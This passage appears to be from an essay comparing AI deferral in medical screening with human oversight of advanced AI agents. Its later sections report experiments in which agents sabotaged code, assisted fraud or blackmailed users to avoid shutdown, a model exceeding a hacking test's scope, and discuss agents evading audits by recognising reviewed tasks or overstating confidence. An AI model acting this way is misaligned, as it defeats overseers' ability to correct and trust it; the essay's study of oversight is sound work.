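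The two studies conflict less than they seem to. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of about five percentage points, close to the six-point fall in Poland. AI also hadn't helped these doctors find more growths, so they may never have come to depend on it. There is even some evidence that AI can help doctors learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who had trained with AI got better results in later colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors.

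All these doctors still did every colonoscopy themselves, whereas a clearing system takes some cases away from clinicians entirely. If AI cleared 60% of exams in a service with 25,000 screens a year, the remaining reads would give only four readers the English minimum caseload, instead of ten. A service that let its staff shrink to match would be six readers short if it had to withdraw the AI.

### When a person and an AI do better together

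*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' g is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

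Combining people with AI beat either alone when the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments with the same design, the AI was 73% accurate at both identifying birds and spotting fake hotel reviews. People were 81% accurate on birds, and the combination reached 90%. On hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate and the combination reached 69%, below the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgement. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

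In more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, the AI advised and a person made the final decision. The meta-analysis is therefore fairly good evidence against asking a weaker human to approve every answer from a stronger AI. It is weak evidence about deferral, because only three of the experiments divided the work in advance, and their average gain (g = 0.22) could easily be due to chance. Leibig and colleagues' German simulation, in which the model kept only the exams it was confident about and passed on the rest, is better evidence about deferral.

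Participants in many of these experiments also had no chance to learn when the AI was wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only ten gave participants the correct answers as they went along. Human–AI combinations did worse than the better of the two alone when participants got explanations but no correct answers (g = −0.31). They seemed to do better when participants got both (g = 0.3), but the interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.48). No study had varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain these results.

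Screening is a poor place to learn this way, because few radiologists still remember an image by the time a cancer they missed is found. A service could help by regularly showing its readers old exams with known outcomes alongside the AI's assessment.

Results across health care are similar. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 studies, in which AI generally helped clinicians, but teams of clinicians and AI outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Teams also did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI deferred the case to the other. This is some evidence against deferral, though a deferral rule based on data about which cases each handles better may do better than average.

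### The case for deferral in advanced AI

Developers increasingly use AI agents to carry out long tasks, such as writing software, with little supervision. Nobody can check every step, so many people hope that more advanced systems will do the routine work and ask a human when they are unsure.

Medicine gives this hope some support. Scotland's diabetic eye programme has relied on deferral for more than a decade. A cautious threshold, like ChestLink's in the Danish study, limits both the software's usefulness and the damage it can do. Utah's staged pilots show that human authority can be reduced gradually.

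### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, worked out mathematically how an ideal agent could do this. Their agent chooses actions to earn reward, and it has a mentor, such as a human, who can choose an action on its behalf. At each step:

1. The agent assigns a probability to each of many possible models of how the world works, based on what it has observed so far.
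2. It takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a level β, such as 95%, and ignores the rest.
3. It looks for the plan with the best worst case, meaning the highest expected reward under whichever of those models is least favourable to the plan.
4. It estimates how well the mentor would do, using one model of the world and one of the mentor, both drawn at random according to their probabilities. It defers if this estimate beats its own worst case by more than a random margin, or if its own worst case is zero.

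Suppose a familiar plan earns 0.6 under every model. A new plan earns 0.9 under a model with a probability of 97%, but 0 under another with a probability of 2%. With β at 95%, the agent considers only the first model and chooses the new plan. With β at 98%, it has to consider both models. The new plan's worst case is then 0, so the agent chooses the familiar plan.

Cohen and Hutter proved that this agent eventually earns at least as much reward as its mentor, and that the probability of it asking for help falls towards zero. They also proved that, for any unprecedented event in a very broad class, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not be the first to cause it, even if nobody can define the event in advance. This is because one of the agent's models matches reality until the event happens and predicts no reward afterwards. No observation before the event can count against that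 model, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps taking it into account.

The probability that the agent breaks the precedent is at most

(1 − β) / w

where w is the probability the agent gave that gloomy model at the start. If w is one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% requires β to be above 99.999999%. An agent that pessimistic might ask its mentor about almost everything for a very long time, and the proof sets no limit on how long.

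The proof also assumes that the agent's candidate models include the true model of the world and the true model of the mentor. It rules out only catastrophes that the mentor would never cause. The agent would need too much computation to build, except with very simple sets of models. Cohen and Hutter hope that practical approximations will keep its safety properties, but the proof doesn't show that they would, and it doesn't apply to AI systems trained in other ways.

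This design is better in one respect than asking a person to approve the AI's plans, because the mentor chooses the action. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor who only watches and intervenes may not recognise that a plan leads to disaster, even if they would never have come up with it. Dratsch's results suggest that this is a realistic worry.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A screening model performs one task on one kind of image. The screening service knows roughly how many women have cancer, and biopsies and later diagnoses eventually reveal most of the model's mistakes, though a modest fall in sensitivity can take years to show. An AI agent may get tasks that nobody has tested it on and that have no known rate of serious errors for comparison. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems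 might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on tests of this, but training may only have taught the models to do well on the tests.

An advanced system may also be better at the task than the person it defers to. Deferring may then add almost nothing to accuracy, as with the two best products in the Dhaka tuberculosis test. Human review could still be worth some loss of accuracy if its purpose is to stop a system that is pursuing the wrong goal, but a reviewer who can't follow the system's work may not notice that the goal is wrong either.

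Unlike a mammography model, which has no stake in whether a radiologist reads an exam, AI agents have sometimes acted as if they had a stake in escaping human control. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, describe experimental scenarios in which agents sabotaged code or assisted fraud, and recall earlier ones in which models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. Outside such scenarios, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, with internet access and without the usual safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This shows that an agent can exceed the limits of its task without asking, though not that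 the model was trying to avoid review.

Random audits work in screening because the model can't tell which exams someone will check. If an agent takes a harmful shortcut in 1% of its tasks, auditors who review 500 random tasks should find about five shortcuts. But if the agent can tell which tasks they will review and behaves well on those, they will find none, however many they review. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the related problem that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

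### Would monitoring notice?

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search that worked much like a deferral system. The company was looking for cases in which its Claude models had broken into outsiders' computer systems during tests. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts (records of what the models did) and found three incidents, but it left out a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and sent 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) to Claude, rather than a person, for review. One person spending a minute on each would have needed about 85 working years.

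The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is reassuring, but finding four out of four known incidents is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as about 40%. The count also has a form of verification bias, because people had already found all four incidents. A Claude model may share some blind spots with the Claude models it reviews.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, considers a broader claim. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) was low. The reviewers' best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, not because of safeguards or training. They were not confident that Anthropic's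 methods would detect a higher risk. A normal result from a screening test of unknown sensitivity would leave the same doubt. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but the reviewers report that the company removed nothing and that their conclusions stayed the same.

Monitoring may also be getting harder. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

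### What overseers can borrow from screening

The numbers from screening don't carry over to overseeing advanced AI. Saving 3,600 reads for each missed cancer, as in AITIC, may be reasonable when each miss harms one person and doesn't affect the next exam. But if an overseer misses an agent that is disabling its own monitoring, every later check may be useless.

Withdrawing human authority in stages only partly works for advanced AI. When physicians approve an AI's first 250 prescription renewals, their agreement is useful evidence about the next 1,000 if the AI works the same way after they step back. An agent that can tell which stage it is in might behave differently. Stages are still worth having because they limit the harm from ordinary mistakes, but such an agent's good behaviour under close review is weak evidence of how it will behave with less review.

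The methods for testing human checkers transfer better to overseeing advanced AI. Overseers can plant records of harmful behaviour among an agent's ordinary records and count how many the reviewers, human or AI, catch. This would measure the reviewers' sensitivity only to the kinds of harm that the overseers planted. For a sample of tasks, reviewers can also wait to see the agent's plan until they have decided what they would do themselves. A company that may need to take work back from its agents has to keep enough people in practice at that work, just as a screening service does.

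Overseers should also be wary of relying on the AI to flag its own uncertainty. A system that is confidently wrong won't flag its mistakes, and a system could also overstate its confidence to avoid review. Some of Utah's proposed rules apply regardless of the AI's confidence. Under one, a patient on a blood thinner who reports bleeding would go to a physician whatever the AI concludes. A similar rule for agents could require a person to approve certain actions, such as deleting records or connecting to an outside system, with separate software blocking those actions until then.
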